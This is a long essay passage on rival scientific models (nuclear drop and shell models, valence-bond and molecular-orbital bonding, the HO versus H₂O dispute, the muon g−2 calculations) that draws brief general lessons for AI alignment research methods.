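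Early versions of the model gave only the first three magic numbers. In a simple bowl-shaped field, shells fill up at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen corrected this in 1949 by assuming that a nucleon's energy depends strongly on whether it spins in the same direction as it orbits. This dependence lowers one level of each higher shell so much that it joins the shell below. Adding a level with room for 10 raises 40 to 50, and adding one with room for 12 raises 70 to 82.

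The model accounts for the fall in tin very well. *Shell-model study of exotic Sn isotopes with a realistic effective interaction* (2010) calculates that two neutrons added to tin-132 are bound by 5.92 MeV, compared with a measured 5.916 ± 0.15 MeV. But this calculation covers only what the extra neutrons contribute and takes the binding energy of tin-132 as given, so it could not replace the drop formula as a quick way to get the total binding energy.

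The shell model also covers properties that a drop doesn't have. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* lists spin, magnetism and gamma decay among those a classical liquid cannot explain. But shell calculations become difficult or impossible with too many nucleons, as National Academies Press' *Nuclear Physics* points out, and physicists then turn to simpler models. They also use Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson's collective model, which adds rotations and vibrations of the whole nucleus to the shell picture.

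The drop and shell models make opposite assumptions about the same particles. In the drop model, nucleons push and pull so strongly on their neighbours that none can move far on its own, whereas in the shell model they move almost independently. Physicists disputed this in the 1930s. Niels Bohr, Aage's father, argued that nobody could treat nucleons as independent, because the force between two of them is about as strong as the force between one nucleon and all the rest.

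Physicists later found a good reason why both models work. The Pauli exclusion principle forbids two identical nucleons from being in the same state. A collision would have to knock nucleons into empty states, but in an undisturbed nucleus the states within reach are full. Most of the collisions Bohr expected therefore can't happen, and the nucleons move almost freely even though the forces between them are as strong as he thought.

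Physicists now use the models together in everyday research. In a 2015 study, Knöbel and colleagues tested whether the shell at 82 neutrons weakens in cadmium, which has two fewer protons than tin. Earlier researchers had inferred the mass of cadmium-130 from its radioactive decay, and some took the result as a sign of weakening. Knöbel's team made the nuclei by breaking up uranium, measured their masses by timing them as they circled a storage ring, and subtracted the masses predicted by the drop formula. The remainder, the shell effect, was as strong in cadmium as in tin. Based on five ions, the team found cadmium-130 to be 0.6 MeV lighter than the earlier estimate. *Precision masses of neutron-rich platinum and gold nuclei reveal enhanced N=126 shell strength below doubly-magic 208Pb* (2026) takes a similar approach to the next magic number.

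### Two theories of the bond in methane

Chemists use two theories of bonding, both based on quantum mechanics. Valence-bond theory, which Linus Pauling and John Slater developed around 1931, describes a molecule as atoms joined by pairs of electrons, each pair shared between two neighbouring atoms. In molecular-orbital theory, which Friedrich Hund and Robert Mulliken developed at about the same time, the electrons occupy orbitals that spread over the whole molecule. An orbital is a mathematical function that describes a single electron.

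Methane has a carbon atom in the middle and four hydrogen atoms at the corners of a tetrahedron. In the valence-bond picture, it has four identical two-electron bonds, one to each hydrogen, which explains its shape. In the molecular-orbital picture, the same eight electrons fill one orbital that covers the molecule evenly and three others, equal in energy, whose wavefunctions are positive on one side and negative on the other.

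Some chemists thought an experiment on methane had decided between these pictures by proving that the bonds of valence-bond theory don't exist. The experiment uses light to knock electrons out of the molecule and measures how much energy this takes. Four identical bonds would seem to give a single value, but the experiment gives two, at roughly 14 and 23 electronvolts.

The argument is wrong. Call the four bond orbitals b₁ to b₄. The spread-out orbitals are just sums and differences of them:

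$$\tfrac12(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4),\quad \tfrac12(b_1+b_2-b_3-b_4),\quad \tfrac12(b_1-b_2+b_3-b_4),\quad \tfrac12(b_1-b_2-b_3+b_4)$$

If all four orbitals are full, swapping one set for the other leaves the joint description of the eight electrons unchanged, so every predicted property of the molecule stays the same. After an electron has left, the gap could be in any of the four bonds, and quantum mechanics requires combining all four possibilities. If α is the energy with the gap in one particular bond and β measures the coupling between two bonds, one combination has energy α + 3β and three have energy α − β, which gives two values, as in the experiment. Hiberty and Braida (2018), in *Pleading for a Dual Molecular-Orbital/Valence-Bond Culture*, make the same argument for water and conclude that it makes no sense to ask which orbitals are the real ones.

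The simplest versions of the theories do disagree about something else, which is how well the two electrons in a bond avoid each other. Let c be an orbital on the carbon and h one on a hydrogen, and ignore the small difference between the atoms. Simple molecular-orbital theory puts both electrons into c + h. Multiplying this out gives

$$c(1)h(2)+h(1)c(2)\;+\;c(1)c(2)+h(1)h(2)$$

The first two terms have one electron on each atom, and the last two have both electrons on the same atom. Electrons repel each other, so the last two should count for less, but here all four terms count equally. Simple valence-bond theory keeps only the first two terms, so it never allows both electrons on one atom, which is too strict.

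Each theory can repair its own mistake. Molecular-orbital theorists mix in a little of the arrangement with both electrons in c − h, which cancels part of the excess. Valence-bond theorists add some of the missing "ionic" terms. Both end up with

$$c(1)h(2)+h(1)c(2)+\lambda\,[\,c(1)c(2)+h(1)h(2)\,]$$

and both choose the λ that gives the lowest energy, so they get the same λ.

An approximate calculation of this type can never give an energy below the true one, so both camps can use the lowest energy as the criterion for comparing their descriptions. Shaik, Danovich and Hiberty (2021), in *Valence Bond Theory*, report that the best valence-bond description of methane with a single configuration lies 41 kilocalories per mole below the standard molecular-orbital one. Breaking one of methane's bonds takes about 105 kilocalories per mole. A calculation that allows every arrangement of the eight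 electrons in eight orbitals is only 7.5 lower than the valence-bond result. According to Hiberty and Braida, that full calculation has 1,764 configurations whichever theory the chemist starts from, and the results are nearly equivalent.

### Why chemists fought about it anyway

Slater and others were already saying in the 1930s that valence-bond theory and molecular-orbital theory converge and that there was no point in arguing over which was better, but the argument went on for decades. Pauling wouldn't include any molecular-orbital diagrams in his famous book on the chemical bond. Valence-bond theory dominated until the 1950s and then fell so far out of favour that many students learned it had been refuted.

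The standard objection to valence-bond theory is that it fails for oxygen. Liquid oxygen is magnetic because each molecule has two unpaired electrons. Simple molecular-orbital theory predicts this, while drawing an ordinary double bond between the atoms pairs up all the electrons and predicts no magnetism. But Pauling's 1931 valence-bond description replaced the double bond with a pair of three-electron bonds, which gave the molecule two unpaired electrons. Galbraith, Shaik and colleagues (2021) complain in *Valence Bond and Molecular Orbital* that introductory textbooks still present oxygen as a failure of valence-bond theory.

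Cyclobutadiene, a square ring of four carbon atoms, is a better example of a real failure. Early valence-bond calculations predicted that it would be more stable than benzene, but it is so reactive that chemists had great trouble making it. George Wheland, who had worked on the theory with Pauling, traced the error to ionic terms that the calculations had left out. Shaik, Danovich and Hiberty, who champion valence-bond theory, accept that this was a mistake. They add that simple molecular-orbital theory was right about the molecule only by luck, because it used the wrong description of the electrons.

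*A Conversation on VB vs MO Theory* (Hoffmann, Shaik and Hiberty, 2003) is a debate, written as a dialogue, about valence-bond and molecular orbital theory. Roald Hoffmann, who shared a Nobel Prize for work based on molecular orbitals, says that the theories are equivalent only in their refined forms, and that practising chemists mostly think with the simple ones. He concedes that valence-bond theory could have produced the great successes of molecular orbital theory, but says that it didn't. When Hiberty mentions that others derived Hoffmann's own rules for certain reactions from valence-bond ideas, Hoffmann replies that the molecular orbital derivation came first.

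Hoffmann makes an important point for pluralists. Two theories can be equally correct and still lead people to different discoveries, so people can't tell from their equivalence which is worth pursuing. By the end the three agree that molecular orbitals are better for spectra, large molecules and reactions in which symmetry matters, while valence bonds are better for following electrons through a reaction and estimating the energy barrier. Shaik also suggests that molecular orbitals won partly because they were easier to program, and chemists chose the theory they could calculate with.

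### Can two inconsistent models both be true?

Models of the nucleus have troubled philosophers more than models of the chemical bond. Scientific realists believe that a model's success is a sign that it is at least roughly true. In 2011, Margaret Morrison asked how that could hold for the nucleus, which physicists describe with a family of successful models that contradict one another. She called this the problem of inconsistent models.

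Realists usually answer that each model is partly true. The drop model might be right about how fission releases energy and wrong about the nucleus being a fluid. Massimi (2018) explains in *Perspectival modeling* that calling the models partly true doesn't remove the contradiction if each is right about an essential property of the nucleus and those properties exclude one another.

In 2006 Ronald Giere offered a solution that philosophers call perspectivism. He held that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective", and that a model is a perspective on its object, much as a photograph is. On this view, the nucleus is a drop from one perspective and a set of shells from another. Morrison replied that this is a more sophisticated form of instrumentalism, the view that models are only tools for making predictions. Rivadulla (2016), in *Models, representation and incompatibility*, uses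 the nuclear models to argue for a form of instrumentalism.

Michela Massimi defends perspectivism by arguing that the contradiction arises only if a good model has to match the essential features of its object one by one. She thinks this asks too much. Her son's toy model of the Forth Bridge matches many features of the real bridge but isn't a scientific model. She also argues that some models are used to explore what might exist, as when physicists at CERN use many models to search for unknown particles, and that these models can conflict without harm. This seems right for particle searches, but it helps less with the drop and shell models, which describe something already known to exist.

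*Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (Chakravartty, 2010) offers a simpler answer. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already full of salt. Its disposition to dissolve under certain conditions is a fact from every perspective. In the same way, two models that seem to contradict each other may describe how one thing behaves under different conditions. *Models of the Nucleus* similarly argues that the drop and shell models conflict about what the nucleus contains but agree about the processes that experiments reveal.

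An instrumentalist could accept nearly all of this, since saying that a nucleus behaves like a drop when it splits also just summarizes results. The case for realism is stronger once someone can explain why each model works where it does. The exclusion principle explains much of this for the nucleus, and chemists can explain it exactly for the chemical bond.

### Rivals or tools?

The two theories of the bond are tools for approximating the same equation, and when they disagree, chemists know that at least one of the approximations is too rough. Their supporters competed for students, funding and space in textbooks, but the finished theories never differed on any fact about methane.

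The nuclear models began as rivals, but physicists now use them as tools. Bohr's objection was about how nucleons move, and he could have been right. The rivalry ended because both models had to fit the same measured masses, and because physicists worked out how nucleons could move almost freely despite the strong forces between them. Physicists can also turn to a deeper theory. *Mass measurements of 99-101In challenge ab initio nuclear theory of the nuclide 100Sn* (2021) describes calculations that start from the basic forces between nucleons and now extend to nuclei as heavy as tin.

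Neither case is yet a good precedent for alignment. Interpretability, oversight and the theory of agency are not approximations to one known equation, so there is no guarantee that refining them will make them converge. They might still do different jobs, as the drop and shell models do. To show that, researchers would have to say in advance which kinds of failure each approach catches and which it misses, just as physicists know not to trust the drop formula near a magic number. And when the probe and the second model give conflicting results about the AI that runs a company's servers, the company has nothing like a mass measurement to show which is right.

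Even good tools can mislead outside the range where people have tested them. When Knöbel and colleagues compared several models of nuclear masses, the models followed similar trends for cadmium nuclei with fewer than 82 neutrons and became unreliable at 82. Beyond 82, where there were almost no measurements, their predictions diverged widely. Alignment methods have the same problem with future AI, but it is more serious there, because physicists could make the missing nuclei and a wrong prediction about cadmium does no damage.

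## Did tolerating rivals help chemists settle the formula of water?

The two theories of the chemical bond converge because they approximate the same known equation. Chemists in the early nineteenth century had no such equation for atoms, and they disagreed for about fifty years over whether water was HO or H₂O. They eventually agreed, so rival theories can converge even when nothing guarantees it. Hasok Chang uses this history to defend pluralism in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), where Shimi found some of his examples.

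### Why weighing could not settle it

A chemist who breaks up 9 grams of water gets 1 gram of hydrogen and 8 grams of oxygen. If each molecule has one atom of each element, an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If each molecule has two hydrogen atoms, the same 8 grams of oxygen contain half as many atoms as the hydrogen does, so each weighs 16. For a molecule with m hydrogen atoms and n oxygen atoms, and with hydrogen's weight set at 1, the weight of an oxygen atom is

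$$w_O = \frac{8m}{n}$$

A chemist who knew either water's formula or the atomic weights of its elements could work out the other. Chang (2012) points out in *Water* that John Dalton knew neither when he published his atomic theory in 1808.

Weighing more compounds doesn't settle the formula of water, because each new compound adds a known ratio but also another unknown formula. Hydrogen peroxide, which Louis Jacques Thénard discovered in 1818, has 16 grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. Its formula is HO₂ if an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H₂O₂ if it weighs 16 times as much.

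Dalton escaped the circle with a rule of simplicity. Water was the only compound of hydrogen and oxygen he knew, so he assumed it had one atom of each, and he admitted that he couldn't be certain. Other chemists made other choices. Three of the systems that Chang lists are:

| Chemist | Weight of oxygen | Weight of silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
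| Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H₂O | AgO |
| Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H₄O₂ | Ag₂O |

Gerhardt's formula for water represents twice the usual quantity but has the same proportion of hydrogen to oxygen as H₂O. Silver oxide contains 13.5 times as much silver as oxygen by weight, and all three rows give that figure, so weighing could not show that any of these chemists was wrong.

### Five ways of working

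In *Is Water H2O?*, Chang sorts the chemists into five "systems of practice", which differed in methods and aims as well as in theory. Analytical chemists concentrated on measuring weights and did not try to explain the results. Their measurements supplied the proportions that any formula had to fit.

Other chemists started from experiments with the battery. They ranked the elements by which electrode each one went to, and attributed chemical reactions to attraction between oppositely charged atoms. This explained why atoms combine, which the analysts didn't try to do.

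Amedeo Avogadro started from Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac's finding that two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen to give two litres of steam. In 1811 Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of any gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If a litre held 100 molecules, then 100 molecules of oxygen would have to supply the oxygen for 200 molecules of steam, so every oxygen molecule must have split in two. Avogadro concluded that oxygen gas consists of paired atoms, O₂, that hydrogen gas is H₂, and that water is H₂O.

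That is the modern answer, but most chemists thought he had invented the pairs to save his assumption. They wondered why two identical atoms should stick together, and why a third shouldn't join them. Those who explained bonding by electricity objected more specifically that two oxygen atoms would have the same charge and ought to repel each other. Jean-Baptiste Dumas later measured the densities of vapours, and his results seemed to require four atoms in a molecule of phosphorus and six in one of sulphur, which made the pairs look even more arbitrary.

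Many organic chemists then stopped speculating about atoms and classified compounds by which parts were interchangeable. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen replaced by an ethyl group (a cluster of carbon and hydrogen), and ether as water with both replaced. In 1850 he tested this by making an ether from one ingredient that supplied ethyl and another that supplied methyl, a smaller group. Chemists who gave oxygen a weight of 8 thought an ether molecule had only one such group, which implied that the reaction would produce a mixture of two ordinary ethers. Williamson got a single new ether containing both groups. One oxygen atom evidently held two groups together, and if water was built the same way, it had two hydrogens.

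Chemists using the fifth system, which grew out of the study of crystals, tried to determine how atoms are arranged in space. The system became more important later, when chemists worked out that carbon's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

### Cannizzaro's course and the Karlsruhe congress

In 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro published an outline of the chemistry course he taught in Genoa. He accepted Avogadro's assumption and used it to weigh molecules, since a gas that is nine times as dense as hydrogen must have molecules nine times as heavy. He set the hydrogen molecule at 2, and then used chemical analysis to divide each molecule's weight among its elements. Some of his results were:

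| Substance | Weight of molecule | Hydrogen in it | Oxygen in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen gas | 2 | 2 | |
| Hydrochloric acid | 36.5 | 1 | |
| Oxygen gas | 32 | | 32 |
| Water | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Alcohol | 46 | 6 | 16 |
| Acetic acid | 60 | 4 | 32 |

The quantity of oxygen in a molecule is always a multiple of 16, taking a hydrogen atom as 1. Cannizzaro took the smallest such quantity to be the atom, so oxygen weighs 16 and water is H₂O. A new compound with only 8 parts of oxygen would have overturned this, but chemists found none.

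Cannizzaro also had a check that did not depend on gases. The heat needed to warm one atom by a degree is roughly the same for many solid elements. Multiplying an element's atomic weight by the heat needed to warm a unit weight of it by a degree gives a measure of this heat, which is about 6.7 for bromine and 6.9 for iodine. Chemists disagreed about whether mercury's atomic weight was 100 or 200. The measure for mercury is 3.2 if its atomic weight is 100 and 6.5 if it is 200, so the check supported 200, the value Cannizzaro had already got from vapour densities.

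There was still some evidence against Avogadro. A few substances, such as sal ammoniac, gave vapours much lighter than their formulas allowed. Cannizzaro suggested that these substances break up when heated, so the chemist is weighing a mixture of lighter gases. The chemist Hermann Kopp offered the same explanation.

In September 1860 chemists from across Europe met in Karlsruhe to discuss the confusion. Wurtz, one of the organisers, put the attendance at 140 in his *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe* (1929), published long after his death, while the city's technical university counts 127 chemists from 12 countries (KIT, 2010). The invitation promised that nobody would have to abide by any resolution. August Kekulé, who had proposed the meeting, complained that people mixed incompatible notations, taking HO for water from one system and H₃N for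 ammonia from another. Dumas warned that the disorder threatened teaching and even the reliability of industrial work. He recalled that twenty years earlier everyone had relied on Berzelius's table of atomic weights.

A committee asked whether chemists should return to Berzelius's principles with some changes. Cannizzaro objected in a long speech, urging them to start from Gerhardt's system, correct the atomic weights of several metals, and apply Avogadro's assumption consistently. Kekulé agreed with nearly all of it, though he thought chemical reactions should define the molecule and physics should only provide a check. Adolph Strecker said he would use the new weights in his own papers but thought it too early to teach them. According to Wurtz, several members also disliked the idea of settling scientific questions by vote.

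The congress imposed nothing, but at the end Angelo Pavesi handed out copies of Cannizzaro's course. Lothar Meyer read it afterwards and based an influential textbook on it. Meanwhile chemists were developing the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, which is one for hydrogen, two for oxygen and four for carbon. Valency explained the substitutions that organic chemists had catalogued, and the formulas it gave matched those from gas densities. By the later 1860s most chemists accepted H₂O.

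Not all of them accepted that atoms exist. Kekulé said that the question "belongs rather to metaphysics". The agreement also didn't cover why atoms bond, the question that had most interested the electrical school. Chemists who worked out molecular structures put it aside, and researchers in the new field of physical chemistry took it up.

### Why the two gases appear in different places

Chemists had a separate dispute about how electricity breaks up water. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed a current through water and got hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. Later experimenters stretched the distance to three feet. If the current was splitting molecules, both gases should have appeared in the same place.

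Johann Wilhelm Ritter thought water was an element that turned into hydrogen by combining with negative electricity and into oxygen by combining with positive electricity, so the current wasn't splitting it. Theodor Grotthuss proposed that water molecules formed a chain between the wires. In his account, the molecule at the negative wire loses its hydrogen, its oxygen takes a hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on along the chain until an oxygen is left over at the positive wire.

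No explanation won general acceptance until Svante Arrhenius proposed in the 1880s that some molecules in a solution separate into charged particles, called ions, before anyone switches on the current. Each wire then takes up the ions that reach it. In his book, Chang traces this theory to three rival systems. Berzelius had contributed the idea of charged ions, Michael Faraday had weakened the assumption that simple electrical attraction explained everything, and Rudolf Clausius had suggested that molecules break up by themselves through random motion. Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have reached his theory by the route he took if any of the three systems had driven out the others.

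Tolerance didn't make Arrhenius's colleagues pay attention to his theory, though. Chang retells Arrhenius's story of taking it to his professor, Per Cleve, who said it was very interesting and then said goodbye. Cleve later explained that so many new theories appeared and vanished that he expected this one to vanish too.

### Chang's case for keeping rivals alive

Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, argues that the five systems of atomic chemistry had different strengths, and that none was good at everything. Tolerating all of them also hedged against error, since the theory that looks most probable at the time may turn out to be wrong.

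People can benefit from interaction between systems by combining them for a particular job, as engineers do in satellite navigation, which relies on Newtonian physics, quantum mechanics and relativity, or by borrowing an opponent's results. Competition also makes it harder to overlook the weak points of a favourite theory. Chang is even willing to revive systems that were abandoned long ago.

His most controversial example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed was released when things burned. They thought metals were rich in it and turned into a crumbly "calx" (rust, for instance) when they lost it. In 1783 Joseph Priestley heated lead calx in "inflammable air", which he took to be phlogiston. The calx turned into metal and the gas diminished, as he had predicted. Antoine Lavoisier answered that the gas was hydrogen and had combined with oxygen from the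 calx to make water, which nobody had noticed because Priestley did the experiment over water. Repeating it over mercury did reveal some water. Priestley and Henry Cavendish then decided that inflammable air was water with extra phlogiston in it, which also fitted the result.

Chang concludes that chemists adopted Lavoisier's system too early and too exclusively. Lavoisier's system also included a substance that doesn't exist, a fluid of heat called caloric, and his theory of acids was wrong. At least 23 eighteenth-century authors had connected phlogiston with electricity. Chang suggests that if chemists had kept believing that metals were full of something electrical, they might have tried to extract it and discovered the electron much sooner.

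### The replies

Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, denies that there was a single phlogiston system to save. Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with inflammable air and said it combined with oxygen to make carbon dioxide. Cavendish thought the same two gases made water, and Lavoisier used Cavendish's point against Kirwan. Writers who connected phlogiston with electricity disagreed about what either was. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the connection, went over to Lavoisier in 1785 because he found the new system better for his research on electricity.

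Kusch also doubts that resistance was as widespread as Chang suggests. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 joined them in the 1790s, while six held out. Three of the resisters on Chang's list had died by 1786.

Kusch's main argument is that by the 1790s most chemists had very good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. He grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments and theory alone could not decide the matter, but most chemists had to judge whose experiments to believe. In Germany the dispute came down to whether freshly made mercury calx gives off oxygen when heated. Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt did the experiment in 1793 before more than a dozen witnesses, including students of his opponents, and used some calx that his opponents had sent him. The oxygen he collected weighed as much as the calx had lost. Within months the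 leading German defenders of phlogiston had accepted his conclusion.

This is a good reason for German chemists to have accepted Lavoisier's account of metals. It is a weaker reply to the claim that somebody should have kept working on phlogiston, because people can reasonably work on an idea they don't believe. Kusch's evidence about van Marum is a stronger reply to that claim. If the person best placed to develop the electrical version of phlogiston gave it up because it was less useful to him, it is hard to see who would have pursued it as far as the discovery of the electron.

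In *The Tory Interpretation of History* (2014), the historian Michael Gordin calls Chang's book one of the most interesting he has read in the field, but observes that effort spent on phlogiston would have had to come from other work. Perhaps chemists would have found the electron earlier and the concept of entropy later. Nobody can know, and Gordin adds that we can only judge such alternatives by today's science, although historians are supposed to understand the past in its own terms. In a later paper, Chang accepts that historians cannot avoid some use of the present. That may answer Gordin's complaint about method, but research on phlogiston would still have taken effort away from other work.

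### Was tolerance the cause?

The best evidence for Chang is that Cannizzaro's course combined the analysts' weights, Avogadro's assumption, vapour densities from Dumas and others, Gerhardt's organic formulas and physicists' measurements of heat. Chemists who all worked in one way would probably not have produced all of these. The route chemists took required several lines of research, although they might have found another route.

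It is less clear that tolerance was responsible. Nobody had the power to impose a system on the chemists of Europe, so the variety of systems may only show that the problem was hard. Tolerance also did little for Avogadro. He was free to publish, but other chemists mostly ignored his idea for decades. In the 1830s Marc-Antoine Gaudin used it to distinguish atoms from molecules and worked out that a molecule of mercury has only one atom. Chemists had forgotten this by the time of the Karlsruhe congress, where Cannizzaro had to remind them.

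Berzelius's work doesn't fit a simple story of progress either. By 1826 he had the formula H₂O and an atomic weight of 16 for oxygen. His reasoning was partly wrong, but the formula was right, and many chemists were still writing HO more than thirty years later. A monist could say that the field would have settled the formula a generation sooner if it had kept to his table of atomic weights. Chang can reply that it would also have kept some of his mistakes, such as a weight for silver twice the modern one, and that nobody in 1826 could have known which parts to keep.

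The Chemical Revolution is the closest comparison, and it doesn't clearly support tolerating rivals. Most chemists dropped phlogiston within about fifteen years, and chemistry flourished afterwards. Lavoisier was also right that water is a compound. But the Chemical Revolution and the dispute over water's formula differ in too many ways to show how much tolerance affected either.

The history supports interaction between rivals more strongly than toleration. Rival groups had accumulated useful results for decades, but chemists settled the formula only after Cannizzaro and others combined those results, which they could do because the groups trusted much of one another's data. Chemists took about half a century to agree on H₂O and more than eighty years to explain the separate gases, but a wrong formula did little harm beyond confusing students and manufacturers. Alignment researchers who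 expect very capable AI within a few years can't count on having that much time, or on their mistakes doing so little harm.

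## What keeps a science together when its methods differ?

Chemists who disagreed about whether water was HO or H₂O still relied on one another's weight measurements. In Germany, the dispute over phlogiston ended soon after one experiment that both sides considered crucial. People who disagree about theories and methods can apparently still do science together if they agree on which results would count against their views.

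### The iron rule

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that scientists share a rule for conducting arguments, which he calls the iron rule. They must try to settle their disputes by empirical testing. An observation tests two hypotheses against each other if it has a possible result that only one of them can explain, given the background assumptions that go with each. The rule covers only public argument. A physicist may believe a theory because it is beautiful or because it fits her religion, but she may not give either reason in a scientific paper.

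Strevens admits that the rule is in a sense irrational, since beauty or philosophical plausibility might be good evidence. He defends it because it leaves ambitious people only one way to win, which is to measure things, often in tedious detail.

He doesn't think scientists read the evidence impartially. One of his examples is the eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to see how far its gravity bends light. Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's about half that. One telescope in Brazil gave a result close to Newton's value. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues set it aside, blaming the Sun's heat for distorting the equipment. They may have been right, but Eddington had hoped Einstein's theory would be confirmed. Even a sceptic who rejected their reading of the photographs could see that the next step was to photograph another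 eclipse. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California did so in 1922, and their results agreed with Einstein's theory.

One criticism of the iron rule is that scientists don't keep to it. Particle physicists spent decades arguing in print for certain theories partly because they were elegant or "natural", meaning they didn't need finely adjusted constants. A more important criticism here is that the rule requires scientists to settle disputes with evidence, but doesn't specify how to recognise when the evidence has settled one, or what to do if two careful measurements disagree. Alignment researchers in all three camps could accept the iron rule and still have nothing to test together. They would also need to agree on a particular test, as physicists and chemists have done in several different ways.

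### Two ways to calculate the muon's magnetism

A muon is a short-lived relative of the electron, about 207 times as heavy, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. In Paul Dirac's theory, the strength of this magnet, in suitable units, is exactly g = 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise g slightly. Physicists call half of this excess the anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles would contribute to it too, so a difference between the measured anomaly and the one calculated from known particles would be evidence of something new.

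For about two decades there seemed to be such a difference. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), the first result from the Fermilab experiment, reported a value 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction of the time.

Fermilab's physicists keep muons circling in a magnetic ring. The muons' spin axes turn slightly faster than their direction of travel does, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to the anomaly:

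$$\omega_a = a\,\frac{e}{m}\,B$$

Here e and m are the muon's charge and mass, and B is the strength of the magnetic field. When a muon decays it emits a positron, and the most energetic positrons come out when the spin points along the direction of travel. The count at detectors around the ring therefore rises and falls about 229,000 times a second.

*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried to avoid steering its own result. Three people who are not among the report's authors set the detectors' clock slightly off its nominal 40 megahertz. The analysts knew only that the true setting lay within a range of 50 parts per million, much wider than the disagreement with theory of about two parts per million. Five groups analysed the data separately, each with its own hidden offset, so they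 couldn't nudge their answers towards one another. They moved to a common offset and compared results only after reviewers had examined each analysis.

The world average is now 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in units of 10⁻¹¹, which I use for the rest of this case. Fermilab's final measurement, accurate to 127 parts per billion, dominates the average.

Nearly all of the anomaly comes from electromagnetism, and theorists can calculate that part with hardly any error. Most of the uncertainty comes from hadrons, the particles made of quarks. Their largest contribution, hadronic vacuum polarization, is only about 7,000 units, and physicists have two ways to find it.

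The older way uses data from colliders. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they sometimes produce hadrons, and the rate at which this happens fixes the hadrons' effect on the muon:

$$a^{\text{HVP}} = \left(\frac{\alpha m}{3\pi}\right)^2 \int \frac{\hat K(s)}{s^2}\,R(s)\,ds$$

In this formula, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the rate of hadron production relative to a standard rate, α is the strength of electromagnetism, and K̂ is a known function. Dividing by s² gives low energies the most weight, and the most common product at those energies is a pair of pions. The answer therefore depends mainly on how often collisions produce two pions.

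In the newer method, lattice calculation, theorists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and solve the equations of the strong force on supercomputers, without needing collision data.

The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group formed to agree on a single prediction, used collider data in 2020 because lattice calculations weren't yet precise enough. Those data gave a value of 6,931 ± 40. *Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026) compares this with the lattice value of 7,132 ± 61 from the group's next report, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). With the lattice value, the predicted anomaly is 116,592,033 ± 62. The measured value is 38 ± 63 units higher, so the apparent evidence for new particles has disappeared.

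### Why the theorists changed methods

In between, a lattice group called BMW had published, in 2021, a calculation with an error below one per cent, and other groups had reproduced part of it and later the whole. Meanwhile, the collider experiments had begun to contradict one another badly. CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk with 34 million pion pairs, found a higher rate of pion production than earlier experiments had. At the energy where production peaks, its result differs from that of the Italian experiment KLOE by more than five standard deviations (Polat, 2026, *New precise measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ cross section*).

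CMD-3 was the outlier, and the Theory Initiative appointed a panel of experts to question its team about every aspect of the analysis in a special series of seminars. The panel found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the other data sets either. They judged that an average of such contradictory results would be meaningless, so they stated in their summary that they were not providing a collider-based estimate.

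Unlike Fermilab's analysts, lattice theorists could know which answer would match the experiment, because Fermilab had published results in 2021 and 2023 and anybody could work out the hadronic contribution that would agree with them. Several groups therefore hid their own numbers from themselves. *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024) describes a collaboration in which a script multiplied the data by secret factors before five groups analysed them. Pairs of groups compared methods first, and the collaboration agreed on a final procedure before it removed the last factors at a joint meeting on 19 July 2024. This protects each calculation from bias towards the known result, but it doesn't protect the Theory Initiative's decision to rely on lattice calculations, which it made when everyone could see that they agreed better with experiment. Still,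 the stated reasons for the decision are good, and they would have been just as good if the lattice value had made the discrepancy worse.

Nobody has abandoned the collider method. Aliberti and colleagues still want an estimate from it, and the experimenters are looking for the error. In November 2026 the BaBar collaboration published a new analysis of collisions it had recorded in California years before (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026, *A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section*). The new analysis separated pion pairs from muon pairs by the angles at which they come out, which differ because muons have spin and pions don't. BaBar's 2009 analysis had identified the particles from other detector signals. The new team also used hidden factors. Before removing them, it checked that the ratio of the measured number of muon pairs to the predicted number,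 which theorists can calculate very well, was the same at all energies.

The pion contribution between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV was 5,259 ± 52, compared with 5,133 ± 38 in 2009. Over the narrower range that most experiments cover, the new result is compatible with CMD-3 and the old BaBar result, but differs from KLOE by 4.2 standard deviations and from the Chinese experiment BESIII by 3.0.

So physicists know roughly where the fault lies but still can't explain it. One possible cause is the treatment of the extra photons that collisions often emit. An earlier BaBar study found that a standard simulation program handles them inaccurately. MUonE, an experiment in preparation at CERN, should measure the hadronic contribution in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons. Theory and experiment agree, but as Aguillard and colleagues point out, the prediction is 4.3 times less precise than the measurement,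 so new particles with a small effect could still exist undetected.

### Fifteen programs for the same equations

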